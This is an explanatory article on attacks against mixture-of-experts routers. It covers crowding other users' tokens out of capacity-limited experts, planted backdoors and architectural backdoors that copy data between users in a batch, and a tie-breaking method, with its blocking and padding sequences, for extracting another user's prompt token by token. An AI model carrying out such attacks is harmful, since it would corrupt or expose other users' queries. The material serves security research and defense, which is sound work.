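# Attacks on the routers of mixture-of-experts models

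## How a mixture-of-experts router works and where an attacker can reach it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given piece of input. A small component called the router chooses which experts run. This design lets developers enlarge a model without a matching rise in the computation it spends on each word. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network) but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when every expert still ran on every input. Shazeer and colleagues later reduced the computation by running only the few highest-scoring experts. The architecture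 is now standard in large language models, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026).

Since 2024, researchers have studied the router as a point of attack. The router decides which parameters process a piece of text, so an attacker who influences it also affects the output. In some designs, one user's text affects the routing of another's. The published attacks plant hidden behaviour in a model, disrupt or reveal another user's query, or overload the hardware that runs the model.

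### One token through one layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens in the text, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with n parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a router to each of those layers.

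Suppose the vector z arrives at such a layer. The router multiplies z by a learned matrix with one row per expert, which gives one raw score per expert. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The router keeps the k highest and discards the rest, a rule with the name top-k routing. The chosen experts each process z, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, write the result as

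MoE(z) = Σᵢ gᵢ(z) eᵢ(z)

where eᵢ(z) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(z) is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top k.

If four experts have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax converts these to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the first two experts run, and the layer returns 0.64 times the first output plus 0.24 times the second. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes this order of steps. Other models, as in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), select the experts first and apply softmax only to their scores, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Both orders select the same experts. If the third expert's raw score rose from 0 to just above 1, the third expert would replace the second, and a different set of parameters would process the token. Small changes near the cut-off can therefore have large effects, and several attacks exploit this.

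A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives z + MoE(z), and a token that no expert processes passes through unchanged. Some models, including DeepSeek's, also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. Li and Rothermel's team found that shared experts never helped in their own training runs and often hurt. Their effect on security is narrow, in that an attacker who redirects a token cannot steer it away from a shared expert.

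Routers vary between models. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the square root of softplus instead of softmax, and its first several layers use hash routing, where a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts. Those layers have no learned scores to manipulate, but anyone who knows the function can work out a token's route from the text alone.

The router is tiny compared with what it controls. In one model that Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, trained, each token is a vector of 768 numbers and each MoE layer has 64 experts, so the router's matrix holds 49,152 weights. The 64 experts together hold about 302 million, some six thousand times as many. Someone who tampers with a model can thus change where every token goes by altering a very small part of the file. (The word "router" also names services that choose between whole models for each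 query, the setting behind the routing benchmarks cited in *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026), and these are a different thing.)

### Tokens choosing experts, and experts choosing tokens

Top-k routing selects experts for each token independently of the other tokens. Zhou and colleagues proposed expert-choice routing, in which each expert instead receives a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it across the whole batch (all the texts the hardware processes together). That number is the number of tokens in the batch times a capacity factor, divided by the number of experts. With 96 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 2, each expert receives 24 tokens.

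By design, every expert receives the same number of tokens, but the number of experts that process each token varies. In one 64-expert model, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, about 3% to more than four, and some to none.

Expert-choice routing has a drawback for chatbots, which its inventors acknowledged. A language model writes one token at a time, and an expert cannot rank tokens that do not exist yet. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* that ranking across a batch of texts, instead of within one text, only partly solves the problem, because the route then depends on which texts are in the batch. According to Li's survey, expert-choice routing did not displace top-k in ordinary text-generating language models, so an attack that needs it has fewer possible targets.

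### Why experts have a capacity

Top-k routing has the opposite problem, since it can send every token to the same expert. Such uneven loads are awkward for hardware. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) designed the model in *Switch Transformers* for TPUs, Google's AI chips, which require the size of every array before the program starts, but the routing is known only while the program runs. GPUs are more flexible, but Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *MegaBlocks* that the usual way of computing all experts at once requires the same number of tokens for each. Developers therefore set a maximum number of tokens per expert, called the expert capacity (or the buffer in some papers). If an expert receives fewer tokens than this, padding fills the remaining space, and if it receives more, it does not process the excess.

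Hayes and colleagues give the capacity as

Bₑ = round(kCBT / n)

for a batch of B sequences with T tokens each, n experts, and a capacity factor C. The reasoning is short. The batch contains BT tokens and each makes k choices, so an even split would give every expert kBT/n of them. C scales that share up or down.

For 8 sequences of 12 tokens, 8 experts and k = 2, the even share is 2 × 96 / 8 = 24, and the capacity is 24C. At C = 0.8 this is 19.2, which rounds down to 19 places per expert. The layer then has 152 places for 192 choices, so at least 40 choices must fail however well the router spreads them. At C = 1.6 each expert has 38 places. The layer's 304 places are more than enough for all the choices, but a popular expert can still overflow because the router may send it up to 96 tokens. Overflow becomes impossible only when C reaches n/k, here 4, because each expert then has room for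 the whole batch.

Some papers define the capacity factor differently. The formula in *Switch Transformers* leaves out k, which makes no difference there because the model uses k = 1. *Turn Waste into Worth* (2024) notes that designers typically set the factor equal to k, which is equivalent to C = 1 in the formula above. In a model with two experts per token, a "capacity factor of 2" may therefore mean either twice the even share or exactly the even share, so a reader comparing attacks has to check which definition each paper uses.

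Systems also differ in how they handle surplus tokens. In *Switch Transformers*, the expert skips them and they pass to the next layer through the residual connection alone, which is called token dropping. Some systems send each surplus token to its next-best expert instead. Hayes and colleagues describe a "vanilla" rule for allocating places when tokens compete. It goes through the batch from first token to last, giving each its first-choice expert if there is room, then goes through the batch again for second choices. The sequence in which tokens claim places is called the dispatch order, and under this rule later tokens miss out if the expert is already full. In *Turn Waste into Worth*, a full expert drops the tokens with the lowest router scores.

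Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped in their training runs. Zhou and colleagues reported that some experts in top-k models exceeded their capacity by 20 to 40%. Both can be true because the first figure describes a whole model and the second describes only its most crowded experts.

Gale and colleagues built software for dropless routing, which avoids dropping tokens. It divides each expert's work into small blocks of fixed size and gives popular experts more blocks. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their models with 64 experts per layer had a validation loss (the error in predicting unseen text) that was 0.15 lower with a capacity factor of 1 and 0.26 lower with no dropping. In 2026, Li and Rothermel's team found a small but consistent advantage for dropless routing across more than 2,000 training runs. Developers thus have a reason unrelated to attacks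 to abandon capacity limits, and some have done so. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or in use.

### How a limit ties one user's output to another's

Companies that serve language models process requests from many customers in one batch to keep the hardware busy. In a model without MoE layers, batching doesn't change the content of the answers, because the computations for one input cannot affect those for another (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*).

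A capacity limit breaks that separation. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with two texts of two tokens each and two experts with two places each. If all four tokens prefer the first expert, the first text's tokens fill both of its places and leave none for the second text's tokens. The expert would have processed both of those tokens if the second text had come alone, so the second text's output may change because of the first text.

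Coming first in the batch only partly protects a text. If each token has two choices of expert, the router places every first choice in the batch before any second choice, so the other text's tokens may fill an expert before the first text's second choices are placed. Expert-choice routing protects the first text even less, because tokens from all texts always compete for places at every expert.

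Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) observed in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when tokens from different inputs compete for places in an expert, the model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for a single text. They listed this as a property of existing designs before anyone treated it as a weakness. A year later, Hayes and colleagues showed, on a model they had modified to limit how many tokens each expert accepts, that an adversary could use it to change the answer another user receives.

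Dropless top-k routing closes this channel, because a token's experts depend on its own vector, which depends on the text it belongs to, and every chosen expert has room. In practice, rounding still makes results depend slightly on the batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that answers from most language-model services vary from run to run mainly because server load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that removes this variation and reproduces results bit for bit. A rounding difference might change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, but it gives an attacker much less influence than a full expert, which drops a computation entirely. Users also still share processors, so one user's load can affect how long another waits.

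### Load balancing

Left to itself, a router in training tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) names two harms: the neglected experts learn too little, and the busy ones become bottlenecks when the experts sit on different processors, an arrangement known as expert parallelism. The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. In *Switch Transformers* it is

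α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

with N the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability the router gives that expert, and α a small weight, 0.01 in their runs. With eight experts in perfect balance, the part after α equals 1. If every token went to one expert with near certainty, it would approach 8. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different device, an adjustable bias for each expert that training nudges after every step to even out the load.

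Balancing makes accidental overflow rarer but gives little assurance against deliberate overflow, because it shapes the router's average behaviour on training text and an attacker picks unusual text. Even ordinary text can lead to uneven use of the experts. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) found this in a DeepSeek MoE model on a set of school mathematics problems, although the model's training had included balancing.

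### The vocabulary of backdoors

Other attacks don't need a shared batch because the attacker has already planted a backdoor in the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a patch in an image, or a condition under which the model runs.

Suppose a firm trains a model to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "routine", using 10,000 labelled examples. An attacker adds a trigger, the meaningless string "qz7", to 100 of the urgent messages and labels them "routine". The poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, is 1%. The trained model sorts ordinary messages well, so the firm notices nothing. But when tested on 200 new urgent messages containing "qz7", it marks 190 of them "routine". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the model does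 what the attacker wants, is 95%.

An ASR means little without two other figures. The first is how often the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is absent. If it already mislabelled 10 of those 200 messages without "qz7", then five of the 95 percentage points are not due to the backdoor. The second is accuracy on clean inputs, since people are more likely to inspect a model that a backdoor has visibly damaged. In an MoE model, the trigger may also work by changing which experts process the input, so researchers looking for such backdoors can examine the routes as well as the answers.

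### What an attacker may control

Whether an attack is a practical danger depends mostly on what its authors let the attacker do. Four positions cover the published work.

An attacker may control the model's weights. Typically this is a supply-chain attacker, who alters a model or part of one before the victim downloads and deploys it. This attacker can retrain the router, replace a single expert or edit a few weights by hand. Someone who can only slip examples into the training data has less control over the weights, because they can't choose how the model is trained. Neither attacker needs access to the victim's servers.

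An attacker who controls the serving code (the program that runs the model) or its settings can force tokens to particular experts, change k, or impose a capacity limit where the original had none. But anyone who can rewrite the serving code can usually read the prompts and replace the answers directly. Attacking the router is therefore useful only if it is easier to conceal or if the attacker can reach only a few settings.

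The cross-user attacks assume that the attacker controls the contents and order of the batch. In the main experiment of Hayes and colleagues, the attacker writes every text in the batch except the victim's and places the victim's last. Yona and colleagues also let the attacker position the inputs, and they assume that the victim's text reappears in the same batch with each query. Ordinary customers don't have this control because the server arranges the batches. Hayes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker's texts will always share a batch with a chosen target.

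The fourth attacker controls only their own prompt, like any member of the public with an account. The prompt's wording determines how its tokens are routed. If the model has a capacity limit, those tokens also fill places that other users' tokens might have taken, but the attacker does not know who those users are or where their tokens are in the batch. Sending many requests improves the odds of displacing other users' tokens, but the attacker still has to guess.

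Apart from what they can change, attackers differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights, the gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes) and the routing decisions. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access to their own copy, and can rehearse an attack there before trying it on a service that runs the same model. The service itself may return only text, or text with next-token probabilities. The main attack of Hayes and colleagues needs the model's output scores but no access to its internals, while that of Yona and colleagues assumes white-box access.

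## Proof of concept for crowding another user's tokens out of an expert

In February 2024, Hayes and two colleagues at Google DeepMind used the competition for places in an expert to change another user's answer. They compare shared batches to early time-sharing computers, which made better use of the hardware but put strangers' work on one machine. Their paper's title borrows the name of an old software flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. When an expert is overfull, surplus tokens miss its computation, but nothing is overwritten. The attacker tries to ensure that the surplus tokens belong to someone else.

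Hayes and colleagues presented this small experiment at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and describe it as a proof of concept in a "toy experimental setting".

### How the attack works

The attacker controls the batch, in which the victim's text comes last, and sees the logits for that text (the raw scores the model gives each possible next token). A commercial service would return these logits only to the victim, if at all.

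The victim's tokens don't reach their preferred expert because they are dispatched after the attacker's. In the paper's example of two experts with two places each, the attacker's two tokens fill the expert that the victim's two tokens also prefer. If the attacker's and victim's texts swap positions, the attacker's tokens are excluded instead.

To use this, an attacker needs text whose tokens go to the same experts as the victim's. Hayes and colleagues found such text by random search. The search starts with arbitrary attacker texts, changes some of their tokens at random and runs the batch. It keeps the change if the victim's logits moved in the direction the attacker wants, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The logits are enough to guide the search because they change when a victim's token loses an expert.

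### The test on Mixtral

Hayes and colleagues ran the attack on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI that has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. The released model has no limit on expert capacity, so every token reaches both of its experts and the attack cannot work. The researchers added a limit, so their result concerns a modified Mixtral.

The victim's prompt was "1+1=". The batch held eight texts of 12 tokens each, 96 tokens in total. With a capacity factor of 1.6, each expert could accept 38 of them. At iteration 60 of the search, the attacker's texts pushed the victim's token out of an expert, and the model's answer changed from 2 to 1.

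The attacker's seven texts contain 84 tokens, each routed to two of eight experts. An even spread would send 21 tokens to each expert and leave 17 of its places free. To fill one expert, the attacker must send it nearly twice as many tokens as an even spread would.

The attack worked with capacity factors of 0.8 and 1.6 and failed from 2 upward. At a factor of 2, each expert has 48 places, which could still fill up if enough of the 84 tokens preferred the same expert. Overflow only becomes impossible at a factor of 4. The attack may therefore have failed between 2 and 4 because this search did not find a suitable batch, and a better search might find one.

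There are two reasons to think a better one exists. First, an attacker can concentrate tokens without searching, as *RepetitionCurse* (2025), a study of overloading attacks, does by repeating a single token. Second, *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open MoE models, found that the models' router sends a given token to the same few experts almost regardless of the surrounding text. It found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. Against a model that routes this way, an attacker could probably compile a list of tokens for each expert and write the crowding texts from it.

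A factor of 2 would not be safe in every model either. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, and found that ordinary benchmark questions sent some experts more than seven times the average load. Imposing a capacity factor of 2 and dropping the latest tokens reduced average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 64.0% to 60.8%. If ordinary text can overflow an expert at that setting, deliberately chosen text should be able to as well.

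Hayes and colleagues also tested the attacker's texts on two prompts other than the one they were built for, and the texts worked on one of them. A real attacker would need the texts to transfer in this way because they cannot see a stranger's logits. They would have to guess the prompt, run the search on their own copy of the model, and hope that the resulting texts also affected what the victim actually wrote. The result shows that an attack need not fit the prompt exactly, but two prompts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

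In a further test, which the paper calls denial-of-expert, an attacker with white-box access tried to push as many of the victim's tokens as possible out of their experts, regardless of the effect on the answer. Within 28 iterations, 6 of the victim's 12 tokens had lost a place. The search had more information than in the main test because it could count dropped tokens instead of inferring them from the logits. But the count measures lost computation and is a poor guide to how bad the resulting answer would be. A token that loses one of its two experts still has the other, as well as the residual connection. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which uses the same capacity formula for image models, makes this point about ordinary overflow.

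In both tests, the attack makes the victim's answer worse. Yona and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors, later classified it as denial of service. The experiment does not show that an attacker could choose what the model writes to the victim.

### Where the victim's text sits in the batch

The attack failed when the researchers placed the victim's text first in the batch, mostly because the dispatch rule assigns the first text to its first-choice experts while they are still empty.

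The text can still lose its second choices, though. Suppose there are three experts, A, B and C, with two places each, and every token has two choices. The victim's two tokens come first and want A, then B. The attacker's two tokens want B, then C. The router places first choices, then second choices:

- In the first pass, the victim's tokens fill A and the attacker's tokens fill B.
- In the second pass, the victim's tokens ask for B and find it full, while the attacker's tokens go to C.

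The victim's tokens have lost expert B to tokens that came after them in the batch. The loss is smaller than in the earlier example because a second choice never carries more weight than the first. With weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the token keeps nearly three quarters of its weighted expert output. So in the Mixtral test, either the search never filled the victim's second-choice experts, or losing them was not enough to change the answer to "1+1=".

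A token's position in the batch matters less under other dispatch rules. *Capacity Overflow* (2026), which uses overflow to trigger a backdoor in vision models, notes that the rule varies between implementations. In batch prioritized routing, described in *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), the tokens with the highest router scores get places first, wherever they are in the batch. NVIDIA's *Megatron-Core*, a library for training large models, drops no tokens by default, but if a developer sets a capacity limit, it also drops them by router probability.

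He and colleagues compared four dropping rules on OLMoE. The figures are average accuracy in percent on the same eight benchmarks, on which the model scores 64.0 without a limit.

| Which surplus tokens the expert drops | Capacity factor 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest in the batch | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| The earliest in the batch | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Random ones | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
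| Those with the lowest router scores | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

They cite the attack by Hayes and colleagues as a reason to avoid the first two rules, under which shuffling the batch changes which tokens the expert drops. Shuffling has no such effect when tokens are dropped by score, but one user can still affect another, because an attacker's tokens will displace the victim's wherever they are in the batch if they score higher for the expert. Dropping by score probably makes the attack harder, since the tokens that most need an expert tend to score highly for it. He and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary questions, so their table doesn't show how much harder.

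### Late tokens within one text

The same rule can harm a user even when the batch contains no one else's tokens. Xue and colleagues trained their OpenMoE models with a capacity limit and measured the share of tokens the experts dropped at each position in a text. On web text and code similar to the training data, the share stayed small even beyond position 1,500. On multilingual text and instructions like those people give chatbots, the experts dropped a large share of the later tokens. The researchers called this pattern "Drop-towards-the-End".

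They attribute this to the router's fixed assignment of tokens to experts. If one expert handles line breaks and a text has many of them throughout, that expert fills up early and has no room for later tokens routed to it. The router learns these assignments near the start of training, when it learns to balance the load on the training text, and the load becomes unbalanced on other types of text. Further training on chatbot conversations made no significant difference.

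Xue and colleagues then studied Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. Neither model drops tokens, so the researchers added a dropping rule, much as Hayes and colleagues did in the same month. Later tokens were again affected most. In both groups' work, Mixtral showed the weakness once the researchers added such a rule.

The effect on answers is less certain. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the OpenMoE chat model's score fell from 4.69 on the first turn to 3.26 on the second, and Xue and colleagues think token dropping probably caused the fall. But in the same table, TinyLLaMA, a small model with no experts to overflow, fell slightly more, from 4.08 to 2.54. OpenLLaMA, which also has no experts, fell by only 0.74. Dropping may well have contributed, but small models can do badly on second turns without it.

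The early part of a user's text can crowd out the later part without an attacker, which is a reliability fault. If the late tokens still lose their places when the text is run alone, the text itself is responsible. If they lose them only when it is batched with other texts, those texts are responsible. The two effects can also add up. In the Mixtral test, the victim's final token, from which the model predicts the answer, came last in both its text and the batch, so it was the last to be considered for a place.

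One remedy in the survey of MoE models is to randomize which tokens in a text have priority. Late tokens are then no longer the only ones to lose their places, although the total number of lost places stays the same.

### Mitigations

One of the three mitigations that Hayes and colleagues consider is to shuffle the batch, so that the attacker can't keep the victim last. Judging by the numbers in their test, this probably helps only partly. Each attacker text holds 12 tokens, so it takes at least four to fill the 38 places. In a random order of eight texts, at least four of the attacker's come before the victim's half the time. The real chance of success is lower, because not all of those tokens will prefer the right expert. Shuffling also makes the search noisier, because the same attacker text gives different results from one run to the next. But an attacker who can send the batch many times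 will still get some favourable orders.

Another defense is to raise the capacity, which stopped the attack in the tests at factors of 2 and above. This takes more memory and computation because the software pads unused places. Full protection would require a factor of 4, which reserves room for all 96 tokens at each of the eight experts, or 768 places for 192 choices.

The last is sampled routing, in which the router draws experts at random, with higher scores giving better odds, instead of always taking the two highest-scoring experts. The attacker then can't be sure which experts will receive the attacking tokens or the victim's. But the victim's tokens will sometimes go to a less suitable expert even when no one is attacking, and the same question may get different answers when it is asked again.

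Dropless routing avoids the trade-off. Hayes and colleagues were doubtful about the practical risk, because an attacker on a real service could not count on sharing a batch with a chosen target.

Other researchers have since proposed adding the same kind of capacity limit for speed, so its use here is less artificial than it may look. Under expert parallelism, a layer can't finish until its busiest expert does. He and colleagues imposed a capacity factor of 1.5 on the instruction-following version of Mixtral, slightly tighter than the 1.6 at which the attack worked. The model ran 1.87 times as fast, and its average benchmark score fell from 74.3 to 73.8. They dropped tokens by score, so the attack, which relies on batch position, would not carry over directly. An operator who adopted this method would still make users' tokens compete for space in the experts, which they don't do in the original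 model.

Capacity limits are also still used in training. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), on trillion-parameter training, reports that dropping surplus assignments worked better than redirecting them to other experts. A limit that applies only in training does not expose customers to this attack, because there is no other user in the batch.

### Stronger versions and related faults

Later work has extended the attack more than it has repeated it. Yona and colleagues used the same interference to read prompts. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov, Shumailov and colleagues call the leakage in both earlier attacks inefficient and describe a far more powerful attack. It works on models without experts, but it requires a supply-chain attacker who can edit the model's architecture (the list of operations it performs).

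The edit adds a few operations that check for a trigger at the start of a prompt. When the trigger appears, they copy data from one position in the batch to another, so that the attacker receives the victim's answer or the victim receives the attacker's. Copying works every time by construction. A third variant pushes the victim's text towards some behaviour, with varying success. With the best choice of layer, it made three small models repeat the victim's prompt in 88 to 100% of trials, compared with 5 to 8% without the backdoor. Küchler and colleagues concede that the attacker still does not control who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person is hard. They consider untargeted eavesdropping the greater danger.

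They also built a checker for such leaks. It labels each user's data, follows the labels through every operation in the model, and reports a leak if any user's output depends on another user's input. Of 1,680 model files from the sharing site Hugging Face, the checker proved 361 free of leaks, for the input sizes tested, and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers to save memory and sets its scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. Nobody had planted it, and Küchler and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit, but it means batching can link users' outputs in models without experts too. The checker handles only models whose array sizes don't depend on the data, so it can't check software that sizes each expert's work to fit the routing.

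*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect of batch-dependent rounding by running the same prompts alone and in a batch of 50, on one processor with fixed weights. The model's top choice of next token changed for 1.0% of the prompts. An operator who sees an answer vary therefore can't conclude that someone has crowded an expert.

Faults in serving software may offer an easier way to disrupt other users. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes tests of open-source serving programs in which the attacker is a normal client who sends valid requests and cannot choose a victim or control the batch. Such requests could corrupt other users' outputs, delay them severely or make the service unavailable. The faults were in features such as scheduling and the reuse of stored computations, and did not involve the router.

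Competition at the router may return in another form. When a model generates answers, each text in the batch contributes one token at a time, and much of the delay comes from loading the weights of every expert that any of those tokens needs. Several recent methods save time by making the tokens share experts. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the router scores of all tokens in the batch, keeps the experts with the highest totals along with each token's top choices, and routes tokens only to those experts. This cut the number of active experts by up to 30%. *BASE* (2026) also fixes how many experts a batch may load. These methods don't cap how many tokens an expert can take, but the tokens compete over which experts are available, and a user who supplies many tokens has more influence over the result.

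How much an attacker could gain depends on how many experts each token keeps regardless of the other tokens in its batch. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) guarantee every token a fixed number of its top experts and let it borrow others that the batch has already loaded. They tested this on Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that normally uses eight experts per token. With three guaranteed experts, the model solved 80.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems when tokens could borrow and 51.2% when they could not. With five guaranteed experts, it solved 80.6% without any borrowing. An attacker who filled the batch with tokens that all used the same few experts would leave the victim's tokens few useful experts to borrow. The victim could then lose many correct answers with three guaranteed experts, but almost none on this test with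 five. Neither Oncescu's team nor Vankov's tested an attacker.

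## Proof of concept for reading another user's prompt through tie-breaking

The crowding-out attack makes another user's answer worse but doesn't reveal their prompt. In October 2024, Yona and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, recovered the text of another user's prompt by exploiting the competition for places in an expert. They describe this as the first attack to extract prompts through a flaw in a model's architecture. It applies to expert-choice routing, where each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the whole batch, and it relies on how the software breaks exact ties between token scores.

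### How a tie reveals a token

Suppose each letter is one token, and the attacker knows that the victim's prompt begins with "ca". To find the next letter, the attacker guesses "t" and puts their own text, "cat", in the same batch as the victim's prompt. A language model computes a token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so if the victim's third letter is also "t", the two "t" tokens reach the first router with the same vector and get the same scores, whereas if it is "r", the scores will almost certainly differ.

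The attacker fills the rest of the batch so that one chosen expert has a single place left for these two tokens. The token with the higher score gets it. If the scores are equal, the place goes to whichever token comes first in the batch. That gives six cases:

| Score of the guessed token | Position of the attacker's text | Guessed token | Victim's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's | Before the victim's | Gets the place | Misses out |
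| Higher than the victim's | After the victim's | Gets the place | Misses out |
| Lower than the victim's | Before the victim's | Misses out | Gets the place |
| Lower than the victim's | After the victim's | Misses out | Gets the place |
| Equal | Before the victim's | Gets the place | Misses out |
| Equal | After the victim's | Misses out | Gets the place |

(The paper's own table lists these outcomes under "target token", but they fit the guessed token.)

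The order of the texts matters only when the scores are equal. The attacker therefore runs the batch twice, once with the texts in each order, and examines the model's output for their own text, without needing to see the victim's. If the guessed token reached the expert when the attacker's text came first but not when it came second, the guess was right. The attacker then adds that token to the known part of the victim's prompt and starts guessing the next one.

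### How the attacker arranges the batch

Yona and colleagues use the term "probe sequence" for the text that contains the guess. The attacker also needs blocking sequences, which fill the chosen expert's other places with tokens that score very highly for it. To find them, the attacker generates random text on their own copy of the model and keeps any piece with a token for which the router gives that expert a probability of at least 0.85.

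Finally, the attacker adds a padding sequence, a long text with arbitrary content, to raise the expert's capacity, which depends on the length of the longest text in the batch. With 32 texts, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has four places for every token in the longest text, so a padding sequence of 40 tokens gives 160 places. The victim's text, the probe and the padding leave room for 29 blocking sequences, each of which must supply five or six high-scoring tokens.

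A larger capacity makes the victim's tokens less likely to fail to reach their experts before the attack begins. But it also requires more blocking tokens, and the other tokens in the sequences that carry them can disturb the victim's routing. Yona and colleagues tried six padding lengths from 20 to 60 tokens, and 40 worked best.

The attacker must also guess where the victim's token ranks among the tokens competing for the expert. The part of the prompt the attacker has not yet read also competes for places, so the attacker tries possible positions one by one.

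Finally, ties must always resolve by position. This depends on torch.topk, a routine that returns the k largest numbers in a list and is part of PyTorch, the software library in which the model ran. Yona and colleagues found that the version for NVIDIA's graphics chips sorts up to 32 items with an unstable method, which can put equal items in any order. For more than 32 items, it uses stable methods, which keep equal items in their original order. The attack therefore needs an expert capacity above 32, which the padding provides. On a CPU, the routine orders ties inconsistently in both size ranges, so the attack would need another method.

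An update to the library could thus break the attack by accident. PyTorch's current documentation for *torch.topk* warns that the order of tied elements may vary between calls, a warning missing from the page for the older release. A library change could also help the attack. NVIDIA's *Top-K*, which documents a newer library, describes a planned default that favours the earlier of two tied items, as the attack requires. So far, that library offers only a faster mode with no guarantee about ties.

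### Checking a known prompt and extracting an unknown one

The attack has two forms, one of which needs far fewer queries than the other. In that form, which Yona and colleagues call the oracle attack, the attacker already has a complete candidate for the victim's prompt and tests only its last token to check whether the candidate is right. That token's vector reflects all the text before it, so a tie there confirms the whole candidate. The attacker knows every text the batch would contain if the candidate were correct, so they can calculate in advance which position to test and which experts the tokens will reach. The check takes two queries to the target model.

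This could matter when a prompt follows a template. An attacker who knew every word of a form letter except the name could check a list of 1,000 possible names with 2,000 queries.

In the other form, the leakage attack, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the prompt and extracts it token by token. For a prompt of M tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attacker may have to try V guesses at each of up to M positions and repeat this M times, so the number of guesses grows as VM². Each guess takes two queries. Extracting a five-letter word, with 27 possible characters at each position, takes at most 27 × 5² = 675 guesses, or 1,350 queries, for one choice of expert and padding.

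### The test on two blocks of Mixtral

Yona and colleagues tested the leakage attack on a model made of only the first two of Mixtral-8x7B's 32 blocks, each with an attention step and an MoE layer. They replaced Mixtral's top-k routing with expert-choice routing. They also rounded the router's probabilities to five decimal places to produce ties, because small numerical errors could otherwise give two identical tokens slightly different scores. A comment in their code calls this rounding a simplifying assumption.

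The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, entered one letter at a time. The attacker chose guesses from 27 characters, the lowercase letters and the space. Each batch held 32 texts.

The attack recovered 996 of the 1,000 words and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. It missed one four-letter word and three nine-letter words. On average, it needed up to about 100 queries to the target model per character.

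To get this success rate, the researchers tried all eight experts in the first layer and all six padding lengths, moving on to the next character as soon as they recovered the current one through any expert. Using a single expert with a single padding length would have recovered fewer characters.

The result shows that the leak exists and that an attacker can exploit it systematically, but the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The test used only two blocks of Mixtral, with a routing rule the model was never trained with, and such a model would not write usable text. Mixtral also normally encodes a common word as one token, so an attacker trying to recover ordinary text would have up to 32,000 possibilities for each token instead of 27.

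Rounding also helps less with a larger vocabulary. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a wrong token's score would match the victim's to five decimal places about once in 100,000 tries. A false match is therefore unlikely with 27 guesses, but with 32,000 the chance of at least one is about one in four. Real scores are not evenly spread, so this is only a rough estimate, and the experiment gives no evidence about how often false matches would occur.

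### What the attack would cost on a complete model

In a model with one MoE layer, losing an expert changes the token's output directly. With two layers, attention in the second block mixes information from tokens that the first layer has already altered, so the probe's output can differ between the two runs for reasons unrelated to the guess. For example, the unread part of the victim's prompt may have pushed an earlier token out of an expert. The known letters also appear in both texts, so one of them may have tied for a place elsewhere.

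To rule out these explanations, the attacker has to work out which experts processed the guessed token in each run. Using their own copy of the model, they force the token through every possible combination of experts and record each output. They then look for the recorded output closest to the one the target model returned.

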